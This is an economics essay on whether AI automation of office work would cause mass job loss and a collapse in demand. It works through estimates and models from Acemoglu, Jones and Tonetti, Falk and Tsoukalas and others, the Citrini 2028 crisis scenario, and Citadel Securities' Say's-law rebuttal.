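For the whole economy, one influential estimate implies that AI will take over too little work in a decade to cause anything close to mass replacement. It uses Hulten's theorem, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978. Under the theorem, when a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's output rises by about the task's share of gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by the percentage cost saving. For example, if a task accounts for 5 per cent of GDP and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the resources saved are worth 0.5 per cent of GDP and can produce something else, so output rises by about 0.5 per cent.

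*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) makes this calculation for AI over ten years. Acemoglu first circulated the paper in 2024, and its inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | about 20% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate | 23% |
| Average saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
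| Average saving in total costs on those tasks | 14.4% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 per cent of tasks. Multiplying that by the total cost saving gives a rise of 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The labour saved is 4.6 per cent times 27 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent of all labour. If those inputs were right, most knowledge workers would have little to fear.

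Progress in AI has since made several of these figures out of date. The 27 per cent came from experiments in which people used AI to help them write or answer customers, but an agent that finishes a task by itself saves nearly all the labour. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, at a time when a firm often had to pay for a custom-built system. General-purpose models have since made automation worthwhile for many more tasks. The exposure figure is based on judgements of what early language models could do.

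Suppose firms automated every task in the original 20 per cent and saved 90 per cent of the labour cost. The total cost of those tasks would fall by about 48 per cent, and productivity would rise by 9.6 per cent, nearly fifteen times Acemoglu's figure. AI would save about 18 per cent of all labour. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how heavily Acemoglu's reassuring result depends on what AI could do in 2023. Even before agents became common, other economists got larger numbers from the same approach. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a calculation by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

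*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways it could raise output. That is a fair criticism of his headline figure. The omissions could affect the outlook for jobs in either direction, because his calculation also leaves out new kinds of work for people.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when the change is large. Jones and Tonetti offer a model for large changes in which every task is essential, so output depends on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. This applies the O-ring idea to the whole economy. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

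They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table gives the rise in GDP for software, about 2 per cent of the economy, and for all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third.

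| σ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 (their draft gives 18 per cent for cognitive labour). Part of their evidence is that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew enormously. When something becomes abundant and people can't easily use it in place of other things, its price falls so far that buyers spend less on it in total. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's similar point that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

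The history of automation also supports the view that people keep working. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, labour's share of business income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. They call their measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. But even if the task estimates are only roughly right, people still earned most of the income after machines took over most of the tasks.

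Weak links are a good argument that human work will keep its value, but a weaker one that knowledge work will. In the thought experiment about cognitive labour, infinitely abundant thinking has a price of zero, so nobody can earn a living from it. All income goes to the other two-thirds of the economy, half of which is labour that can't be done at a computer. The people who do that labour would earn about 78 per cent more in total if former knowledge workers didn't move into their jobs. Of Jones and Tonetti's five examples of work likely to stay human for decades, only negotiating a delicate business deal is clearly knowledge work. The others are helping a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport.

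In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour eventually receives nearly all income if people always have to do at least 3 per cent of tasks, because everything else becomes abundant, but its share falls to zero if machines can eventually do every task. When they assume that automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which case applied. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and the two cases diverge within a few decades.

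### Who gains from AI that works alone

Everyone could keep their job and still see a large change in pay. Ide and Talamàs model a firm in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones, roughly as junior lawyers draft documents and partners handle the exceptions. The effect of AI depends on how much it knows and whether it can do projects alone or only advise.

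| Kind of AI | What changes | Who gains and loses |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, with a junior's knowledge | Experts supervise AI; some juniors move up to problem-solving | The most knowledgeable gain; the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, with a senior's knowledge | AI answers hard questions; some seniors move down to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Only advises | People do all routine work with AI's help | The least knowledgeable gain most |

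The least knowledgeable workers lose from AI that can work on its own, because it competes with them for routine work and because the best experts stop helping them when supervising AI pays better. Ide and Talamàs cite a report from investment banks, where AI was taking over work that used to bring junior analysts into contact with senior partners. AI that only advises gives juniors cheap expert help without competing with them, though it does compete with the seniors who give advice.

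The distinction may explain why studies of AI at work seem to contradict each other. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the studies in which beginners gained most, including one of customer support staff, examined AI that helps people solve problems, while those in which experts gained most examined AI that takes over routine work. If that is right, early results from AI assistants don't reliably predict the effects of agents. A regulator could protect beginners by requiring AI to work only as an assistant, but this would reduce total output.

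Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more projects than AI has the computing capacity to do, so everyone in their model keeps working. They can therefore show who would earn more or less after a reorganisation, but not whether there would be enough work for everybody.

### What happens if AI learns the remaining tasks

Earlier machines were specialised. A tractor could replace farm labourers but could not do office work. AI is general enough that it might learn the bottleneck tasks, and then the new ones, about as fast as people move into them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people must still decide what the computer should calculate and which hypothesis to test, but these decisions are also tasks that AI may learn. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts that automation will come earlier than Jones expects, and that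 the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that much of the gap between such forecasts and those of economists is due to how seriously each side takes weak links.

A person might even lose a task that she does better than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps without stopping. Suppose an analyst is slightly better than AI at the third of five steps. To use her, the firm has to stop the AI, let her read its work and then pass her own work back to it. If the delay outweighs her advantage, the firm lets the AI do all five steps. Being better at a bottleneck task therefore protects a worker only if her advantage is large enough to justify the interruption.

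The loss could also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. A reader who commented on Imas's essay described how this could affect office workers. They become more valuable as AI takes over more of their tasks, because each remaining task matters more, until AI learns the last one and the firm no longer needs them. Rising pay in a heavily automated occupation would therefore be consistent with either a secure future or the last stage before replacement.

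The best reply is that buyers value some work because a person does it or takes responsibility for it, and more capable AI does not by itself remove that value. Parents may want a human teacher, and a grieving family may want a human lawyer to handle the estate. A company making a large acquisition may want to deal with someone whose reputation depends on keeping promises. In Garicano's model, if every task needs a human act and computing is plentiful, all income goes to people, however capable the AI becomes.

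Garicano's main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model had beaten radiologists on some tests. Yet by 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Garicano's explanation is that real-world cases vary, much of a radiologist's value lies in managing patients and communicating with other doctors, and legal liability protects radiologists' jobs, though liability alone would have protected far fewer of them.

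A signature can take very little time. Suppose an accountant used to spend ten hours on a tax return, including one hour to review and sign it. If AI does the other nine, she is in the same position as the worker whose job is 90 per cent automated. If AI later becomes so reliable that a responsible review takes six minutes, each return needs a hundredth of the original labour. The profession would then shrink even if the law required an accountant to sign every return, because people would not file a hundred times as many. To keep most of its members employed, a profession would need clients who want a person to spend time on their work as well as sign it.

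## The case that replacing workers would shrink demand for every firm

People who lose work when a profession shrinks have less to spend, so other firms sell less. A single employer has no reason to count those lost sales, which are called a demand externality, when it decides whether to replace workers. But if many employers replace people at about the same time, each loses customers whom the others used to pay. Firms could then earn less than if they had all held back, even though replacing workers was profitable for each firm on its own.

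### Workers as customers

In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford (2009) argued that jobs are the main way an economy gives consumers the money to buy what it produces. He had seen automation in his own business, which needed people to make, package and deliver disks until customers could download its programs. A committee of activists, professors and technologists had already raised the worry in 1964, in a memorandum on automation to President Lyndon Johnson. Ford's contribution was to imagine machines taking over 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary jobs, with no new jobs for the displaced workers, and to think through what would happen to shops.

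Ford expected the mass market to suffer most. A phone maker needs millions of buyers to keep its costs down, and Ford argued, in a passage quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, that nobody can sell 40 phones to one person, however rich. Hanson replied that inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous but would not stop production, because companies could make what the rich want instead. Any share of income that workers lose must go to owners.

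Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, answered that the shares don't determine an economy's total output. In his scenario, a breakthrough pushes unemployment past 15 per cent. Businesses respond to weak sales by dismissing more workers and automating more, unemployment reaches 20 per cent, and homeowners stop paying their mortgages. He thought lower prices would not rescue them, because many low-paid people would struggle to pay for housing and health care even if everything at Wal-Mart were free. Hanson conceded that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed out that production had fallen in the recession then under way.

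Hanson is more convincing about phones, because an economy can, given time, make fewer phones and more yachts. Ford has a stronger point about total spending, because investment would have to make up for whatever the owners saved, as in the small economy described earlier. Ford argued in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum, that businesses invest only when they expect customers for the final product. If so, they would add little capacity while their customers were cutting back. Spending on AI is at least a partial exception, because a firm may buy AI to lower its costs even if it expects to sell no more than before.

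### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", laid out Ford's sequence in far more financial detail. It is written as an investment memo dated 30 June 2028. The small research firm developed it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, American unemployment has by then reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

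The trouble starts with success. Coding agents improve sharply in late 2025, companies begin to dismiss office staff in early 2026, and profits and share prices rise. Software companies are among the first to suffer, since their customers need fewer licences and can threaten to build programs themselves. They dismiss staff too, and spend the savings on AI. Consumers, meanwhile, let AI agents do their shopping, and the agents avoid the fees that travel sites, insurers and card companies earn from people who don't compare prices. An American home buyer's agent, who used to take 2.5 to 3 per cent of the price, gets less than 1 per cent. (Citrini Research treats this as a loss to the companies, but the home buyers keep the difference.)

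Citrini Research calls what happens next a loop "with no natural brake". Dismissed workers spend less, companies that sell to them earn less, and those companies buy more AI to protect their profits. In an ordinary recession, weak sales would make firms postpone investment, but here they keep buying AI because it replaces a running cost. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its combined spending falls from $105 million to $90 million.

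Many of the dismissed workers find jobs, but much worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are dismissed too. High earners can live on their savings for two or three quarters, so the problem doesn't appear in official statistics until it is well advanced.

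Citrini Research stresses how much office workers spend. It says that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending and office workers for about 75 per cent of discretionary spending, so a 2 per cent fall in office employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. The direct effect could hardly be that large. If the 2 per cent who lost their jobs were average spenders for the group and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5 per cent. The rest would have to come from people who still have jobs but spend less because they are frightened or have taken pay cuts. That may well happen, but fear can fade quickly if layoffs slow.

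Output keeps growing for much of this time. Citrini Research calls the extra output "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts, but the income from it doesn't reach the households that would have spent it. Taken literally, the name is misleading, since somebody receives the income from everything a firm sells. In the scenario, it goes mostly to the owners of AI and data centres. Demand falls short only to the extent that they save the money and nobody else borrows and spends it.

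The scenario's labour share drops from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2028, the same ten-point shift as in the little economy, where sales settled near $87 out of $100. So a deep recession is arithmetically possible if nothing interrupts the process. But workers in the little economy spent 90 cents of each extra dollar, and people earning $180,000 probably spend less.

Debt makes matters worse. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, hold more than $2.5 trillion, and some of that money has financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that customers would renew their subscriptions every year. In the scenario, those loans start to default in 2027. Investment firms such as Apollo and KKR have bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same kind of loan, so in the scenario regulators also demand that the insurers raise capital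 or sell assets when nobody wants to buy.

Then there are about $13 trillion of home mortgages, which lenders made to people with excellent credit records on the assumption that they would keep earning roughly what they earned before. If the product manager's mortgage took a quarter of her old salary, it would take all her earnings as a driver. In the scenario, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11 per cent by June 2028 and early missed payments are rising, although the memo does not describe a full mortgage crisis. The mortgage risk is the most convincing part of the scenario, because a mortgage payment stays the same when wages and prices fall. Citrini Research acknowledges that none of these loops had begun by February 2026.

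The post appeared on a Sunday. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that on the Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, IBM lost nearly 13 per cent, KKR 9 per cent and DoorDash 6.6 per cent, and 16 million people read the post on X. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared it with the words "And you think I'm bearish", according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Monday's fall might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

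The scenario explains only part of the fall in these shares. KKR and DoorDash both appear in it as victims, but IBM, which fell furthest of the three, doesn't appear. Investors also had tariffs to consider, and Brady (2026) reported that European shares fell on the Tuesday as President Trump's 10 per cent rate took effect. The episode is evidence that the scenario worried investors, not that it is likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had published a rebuttal by Thursday.

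Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to establish when such a spiral would stop on its own. Like Citrini Research, Chen offers a stress test rather than a forecast. If new tasks for people appear faster than AI takes over old ones, labour's share of income does not fall. If they appear more slowly but AI progress stays below a certain speed, the share falls to a new stable level. Above that speed, weak demand and automation reinforce each other until labour's share reaches zero, unless governments step in.

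The three outcomes sort the possibilities sensibly, but the mathematics behind the dividing line is weak. Chen assumes that if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, owners spend only 10. Owners in the little economy spend 50, so Chen's assumption doubles the loss of demand. In the proof, the economy becomes more stable as displacement responds more strongly to AI progress, which is the opposite of the stated result. Chen's middle estimate is that firms will eventually automate about half of all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a labour share of zero.

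### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a more careful account of why firms would keep automating even if they saw that it would shrink demand. The model has a sector of N identical firms, each with L tasks to do. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα.

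Workers spend a fraction λ of their wages on the sector's own products. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes this much out of the sector's sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms divide total sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit changes by

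L(sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2),

where ᾱ is the average share automated across all N firms. One firm's choice moves that average by only 1/N as much as its own share. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task equals the integration cost plus its own lost sales, s = kα + ℓ/N, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and choose the rate (s − ℓ)/k, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k lower than the rate they choose separately.

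In an example with w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 10, where each unit of money is $100, a person costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, a saving of $70. A displaced worker recovers $30 and would have spent half of the missing $70 in the sector, so sales fall by $35. The automating firm loses $3.50 of that, and the other nine lose $31.50 between them. Each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for the firms as a group. Automation raises each firm's profit by about 1.2 per cent of its original wage bill, wL, when it could have raised it by about 6.1 per cent. For a firm with 1,000 tasks, that is $1,164 instead of $6,125.

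In this example, firms still gain a little from automating, but only about a fifth of what they could have gained. Workers' total income, including what displaced workers recover, falls by about 47 per cent instead of 24.5 per cent.

Foresight does not help because the formula for a firm's best choice does not include its rivals' choices. Suppose one of the ten firms understands the whole problem and considers stopping at 35 per cent. The table shows that firm's change in profit compared with no automation at any firm.

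| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +$6,100 | −$3,800 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | +$11,100 | +$1,200 |

Whatever the others do, each firm earns about $5,000 more by automating 66.5 per cent of its work than by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everybody would be better off if all firms held back. Promises to hold back are unreliable, since each firm gains by breaking its promise and rivals can't easily see how much of its work it has automated.

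An agreement among only some of the firms would also break down. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5 per cent each and gain about $2,100, while the five outsiders would gain about $3,600 without giving up anything. A member that left would gain about $2,600 instead, so it would leave. Falk and Tsoukalas see this as a reason to tax automation.

More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

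| Firms in the sector | Share each firm automates | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,125 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1,164 |
| 100 | 69.7% | $122 |

Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion that fragmented industries are most at risk is doubtful outside their model, in which workers spend half their wages on the kind of product their employer sells. An accounting firm's staff buy hardly any accounting. When they lose their jobs, they spend less on rent, groceries and restaurants, so even a monopoly accounting firm would bear almost none of the lost demand. Real firms in both concentrated and fragmented industries probably behave much like those in the bottom row.

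Cheaper AI and more productive AI have different effects. If AI becomes cheaper, s rises, and so do both the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would be best for them jointly. The gap between the two stays the same. If AI gets more done per task than a person, a firm that automates more than its rivals can also take customers from them. All the firms try this, so they all automate more and none gains market share. Suppose AI produces 10 per cent more per task than a person, and buyers from outside spend as much in the sector as its workers originally earned. Firms then automate about 77 per cent of their tasks, the jointly best share stays at 35 per cent, and each firm is about $2,600 worse off than if no firm had automated anything.

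### Where the lost spending goes

That last result seems perverse, because the sector is producing more than before with the same number of tasks. It happens because firms in the model always sell everything they make, and when customers have less money, the price falls until they can afford it all. In the original example with ten firms, and with the same $1 million of spending from outside buyers, the sector sells 10,000 units for $1.5 million before automation and for about $1.27 million afterwards, so the price drops from $150 to about $127.

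The $233,000 that firms no longer receive is money that buyers no longer pay. Falk and Tsoukalas call the outcome a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody, but their measure counts profits and workers' incomes in dollars and leaves out the buyers' saving. They acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that it understates the gain in what people can consume. Once the saving is included, lost sales and lower bills cancel, and ℓ disappears from the sum. The total gain per firm becomes

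L[(ηw − c)α − kα²/2],

if everything that displaced workers recover comes from new jobs and their idle time is worth nothing.

The term ηw − c is what a displaced worker goes on to produce elsewhere minus what the AI costs. Both are $30 in the example, so automation brings no benefit to offset the cost of integrating it, and the firms still automate far too much. But the waste now comes from people being idle or in worse jobs. If displaced workers recovered their full pay, firms would automate 70 per cent of tasks, which would also be the best rate for everyone taken together. On this accounting, the reason to worry is how badly displaced workers fare, and falling sales revenue is mostly a transfer.

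The loss of demand stops being a transfer when prices can't fall smoothly. A restaurant with a fixed rent and a printed menu may close or dismiss waiters before it cuts its prices by 15 per cent, and then it produces fewer meals as well as earning less. Lower prices also do little for a household whose largest bill is a mortgage. The financial channel in Citrini Research's scenario therefore adds something missing from Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which doesn't include debt.

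In Falk and Tsoukalas's baseline, owners also spend none of their profit in the sector. If owners spend some of it there, the problem shrinks but persists. If they spent half, the ten firms would automate 63.6 per cent of their tasks, while the joint optimum would still be 35 per cent. The change is surprisingly small, given that half of each $70 saving is $35, exactly what the displaced worker stopped spending. The gap remains because the money firms pay to integrate AI leaves the sector for good. If the engineers and consultants who receive that money also spent half of it in the sector, total sales would not fall and the gap would vanish. If the AI supplier's $30 per task were also spent there at the same rate as everyone else's money, a rate of 35 per cent would be enough to close the gap.

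A single sector can lose money in this way, but the effect on the whole economy depends on how much of that money its recipients spend. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that positive effects on demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, but that concentrated share ownership limits how much of the income from AI goes to consumption. The first finding weakens the most alarming version of the argument, though the second suggests that some shortfall could remain.

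The baseline also holds wages fixed. If they fell from $100 to $80 per task as displaced workers looked for jobs, AI would save less. The ten firms would then automate 47 per cent of their tasks against a joint optimum of 22 per cent, narrowing the gap from 31.5 to about 25 percentage points. Wages could in principle fall until automation saved nothing, but the people who kept their jobs would then earn little more than the cost of the machines. Falk and Tsoukalas don't consider that a solution, and they seem right.

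Letting new firms enter doesn't close the gap either, and can widen it by adding competitors. The recovery rate η makes the most difference. At η = 1 the gap is zero. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the customers it was creating for others. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

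A high rate of automation might itself make recovery harder and erode people's abilities. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models that erosion and reports that it does not change the automation rates in Falk and Tsoukalas's model when all firms are alike. When some firms automate more than others, erosion increases the total loss.

Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a vulnerability and do not claim that firms are already in it. They suggest looking for industries in which profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so that combination would be difficult to explain without lost demand. When they wrote, displacement had not been large or fast enough to produce it.

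### When weak sales cause more automation

Companies in the Citrini scenario respond to falling sales by automating more. In the layoff trap modeled by Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm automates the same share whether sales are good or bad, because it has already replaced any worker whose replacement saves money. The scenario's loop of falling sales and further automation therefore works only if firms have some reason to keep workers in good times and replace them in bad ones.

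In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a firm pays for AI only as orders come in, while it must pay a team of people every month. But people who customise the work, check it and answer for it may earn the firm more from each customer. A team is therefore worth paying for only in a large market.

Suppose each firm in a town pays $100,000 for a full team, and automation halves that. Customers from elsewhere spend $150,000 per firm, and workers spend half their wages in town. The market is then worth $200,000 per firm if every firm keeps its team, and $175,000 if every firm automates. Suppose also that, before wages, a firm with a full team earns 27 cents more per dollar of market size than an automated firm. In the $200,000 market, a full team brings in an extra $54,000 for an extra $50,000 in wages, so each firm keeps it. In the $175,000 market, it brings in only an extra $47,250,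 so each firm automates. The town can therefore get stuck with either full teams or automation.

Falling wages make the bad state less likely because rebuilding a team becomes cheaper, although they also reduce what workers spend. In this example, a 5 per cent fall in wages would leave the town in the bad state, while a 10 per cent fall would make teams worth rebuilding. Banerjee and Wang let wages adjust throughout and find that two stable outcomes can still exist, but under a narrower range of conditions.

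Unlike in the layoff trap, a firm's best choice here depends on what it expects other firms to do. A firm that expects others to rebuild their teams has reason to rebuild its own, and one that expects more layoffs has reason to join in, so a convincing promise of recovery could bring about a recovery. More capable AI pushes firms toward automation. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, firms keep their teams when AI has low or medium autonomy. With highly autonomous AI, both outcomes are possible, and beyond that only automation pays. Banerjee and Wang assume that a human team has an advantage with each customer, and this is the assumption that progress in AI is most likely to undermine.

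Their model describes a city or region, and in its basic version the owners and the AI supplier spend their extra income elsewhere. San Francisco or Bangalore could therefore lose demand while another place gained it. A whole country would lose demand only if the owners and the supplier left part of that income unspent or sent it abroad, and nothing else made up the difference.

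## The case that spending would move rather than disappear

When the firm in the opening example replaced its ten analysts with AI agents, the analysts lost about $1.17 million a year in pay. The firm gained $998,000, the AI company gained $200,000 and the software company lost $30,000, for a combined gain of about $1.17 million. The two amounts match because the firm either keeps whatever it stops paying one party or pays it to another, and the case that spending would move starts from this fact.

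The analysts used to spend $700,000 of their pay, and the rest went to taxes and saving. Total spending therefore stays the same if the new recipients spend about 60 cents of each dollar, even if they buy different things. If the firm charges less for its research, a pension fund that uses it has money for something else. If the firm pays a dividend, a shareholder may put in a new kitchen. The firm may also rent a bigger office, or leave the money in a bank that lends it to a couple building a house. The AI company buys chips and electricity, and for now it may well spend everything it receives, since Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

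Chen estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending, and concludes that layoffs among well-paid office workers would do unusual harm. But people on high salaries usually save more of an extra dollar than people on low ones, so shops lose less when an analyst's pay falls by $100 than when a cleaner's does. Analysts are also more likely to own shares, so they would receive a little of the profit companies make by automating their jobs.

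### Say's law and Keynes's objection

The general version of this argument is Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say (1767–1832). Say argued that people produce things in order to buy other things, so whoever sells a product acquires the means to buy something of equal value. The law is usually summarised as "supply creates its own demand", but Say seems never to have written those words, according to OpenStax's *Macroeconomic Perspectives on Demand and Supply*. The summary is John Maynard Keynes's, and Baumol (1999), in *Retrospectives*, reports general agreement that Keynes did not get the law quite right.

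In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff explains Say's law with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. If they swap, each buys as much as they sell. If they don't, Joe keeps the shoes and Sally keeps the pizza, so in a sense each has "demanded" their own product, and supply still equals demand. This is true by definition, so it is not very reassuring. The problem arises earlier, when Joe and Sally decide what to make. If neither is confident that the other will buy, both may pick wild berries instead, even though each would have liked what the other could make.

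Money makes this more likely. Under barter, Joe can't sell his shoes without buying something, but with money he can sell them and keep the cash. His saving does no harm if somebody else borrows and spends the money. Economists before Keynes expected changes in the interest rate to bring this about. When people save more, banks have more to lend and charge less for it, until a builder who couldn't afford to build a block of flats at 6 per cent finds it worthwhile at 4 per cent.

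Keynes objected that the arrangement can fail. A builder who expects no tenants won't borrow at any interest rate, and rates can't fall far below zero because savers can hold cash instead. If borrowers don't take up all the saving, people's incomes fall until they can't afford to save so much. In the small economy described earlier, sales fell this way to about $87, at which point households saved only as much as firms invested, $26.

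Owners can't solve the problem by buying existing shares with their profits, because the sellers then have the money and face the same choice. The money supports sales only when somebody spends it on newly produced goods or services, such as a new house, a machine or a restaurant meal.

OpenStax gives the usual compromise, that Say's law applies mainly in the long run and Keynes's view mainly in the short run. If that is right, the disagreement about AI is largely about how long the short run would last and whether households and lenders could cope until it ended.

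### Citadel Securities' reply to the Citrini scenario

Citadel Securities takes Say's side in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), its reply to the Citrini scenario, published two days later. The reply begins with the speed of adoption. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining buyers have less to gain. AI might improve itself quickly, but companies would still have to reorganise, satisfy regulators and find the money. Citadel Securities also cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI for work every day was roughly stable.

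That survey is a weak guide to replacement because it covers people's own use of AI, and a firm that hands a department's work to agents may end up with fewer people using it. The evidence is also from February. Anthropic has since earned more in one quarter than in the first half of the year, so businesses were buying far more AI by the autumn.

The reply's next point is that the cost of computing would limit automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take many times more computing than companies now use, and the extra demand would push up its price. Firms would stop automating a task once computing cost more than a person doing it. This limit is real but may be a long way off. In the opening example, an agent costs $20,000 a year and saves the firm almost $120,000 in salary and software, so its price could rise nearly sixfold before the firm preferred the analyst. Expensive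 computing is also income for chip makers and the people who build data centres, so spending would move to them even where the high price saved nobody's job.

Citadel Securities' best-known argument is that output can't keep growing while total demand collapses. In the national accounts, everything an economy produces goes to consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. This is a good answer to the idea of "ghost GDP", in which output grows without becoming anybody's spending. But this accounting identity also holds when output is depressed. The little economy's accounts still balanced when it shrank to $87. To show that output would not fall, one has to explain why somebody would buy more when workers buy less.

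Citadel Securities argues that owners spend or invest their profits and pay taxes on them. Wealthy people do spend a smaller part of extra income than workers do. Using illustrative inputs, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* estimates that each dollar AI adds to the value of owners' assets raises consumption by about 1.6 cents. A company that earns an extra dollar every year might be worth $20 more, so that extra dollar of annual profit would raise consumption by about 32 cents (1.6 per cent of $20). If that is about right, owners' consumption would provide roughly half of the 60 cents needed in the analysts' case, and investment and government spending would have to provide the rest.

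The reply also includes Keynes's mistaken prediction in 1930 that people would be working 15 hours a week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity grew as he expected, but people mostly used the gains to buy more and better things, many of which nobody had imagined at the time. This is good evidence that human wants are very hard to exhaust, but weaker evidence about people who lose their pay, because the families who bought those new things were still earning wages.

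Lichtenberg describes a less encouraging precedent, which the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. If AI repeated that pattern, Citadel Securities would be right about total spending, but many workers would be no better off for decades.

Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster AI adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because demand falls short whenever income shifts from spenders to savers faster than investment grows. That could happen while most people still had jobs.

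### How far the labour share would have to fall

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, tries to find out how large the shift in income would have to be. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for wages, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves. Fish become cheap, and everybody may be better off. Then somebody invents an automatic coconut picker, and the workers have no other jobs to move to. The machines could now produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the island produces only 200 because each owner wants just ten fish and ten coconuts.

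The story depends on two unusual features. The owners want only fish and coconuts, so they don't hire anyone to build a boat or sing at dinner. The 100 workers also don't fish for one another by hand, as they could unless the owners controlled the shore too. The second feature is partly present in a modern economy, since a dismissed accountant can't grow food without land, but the first is much weaker because owners want many other things.

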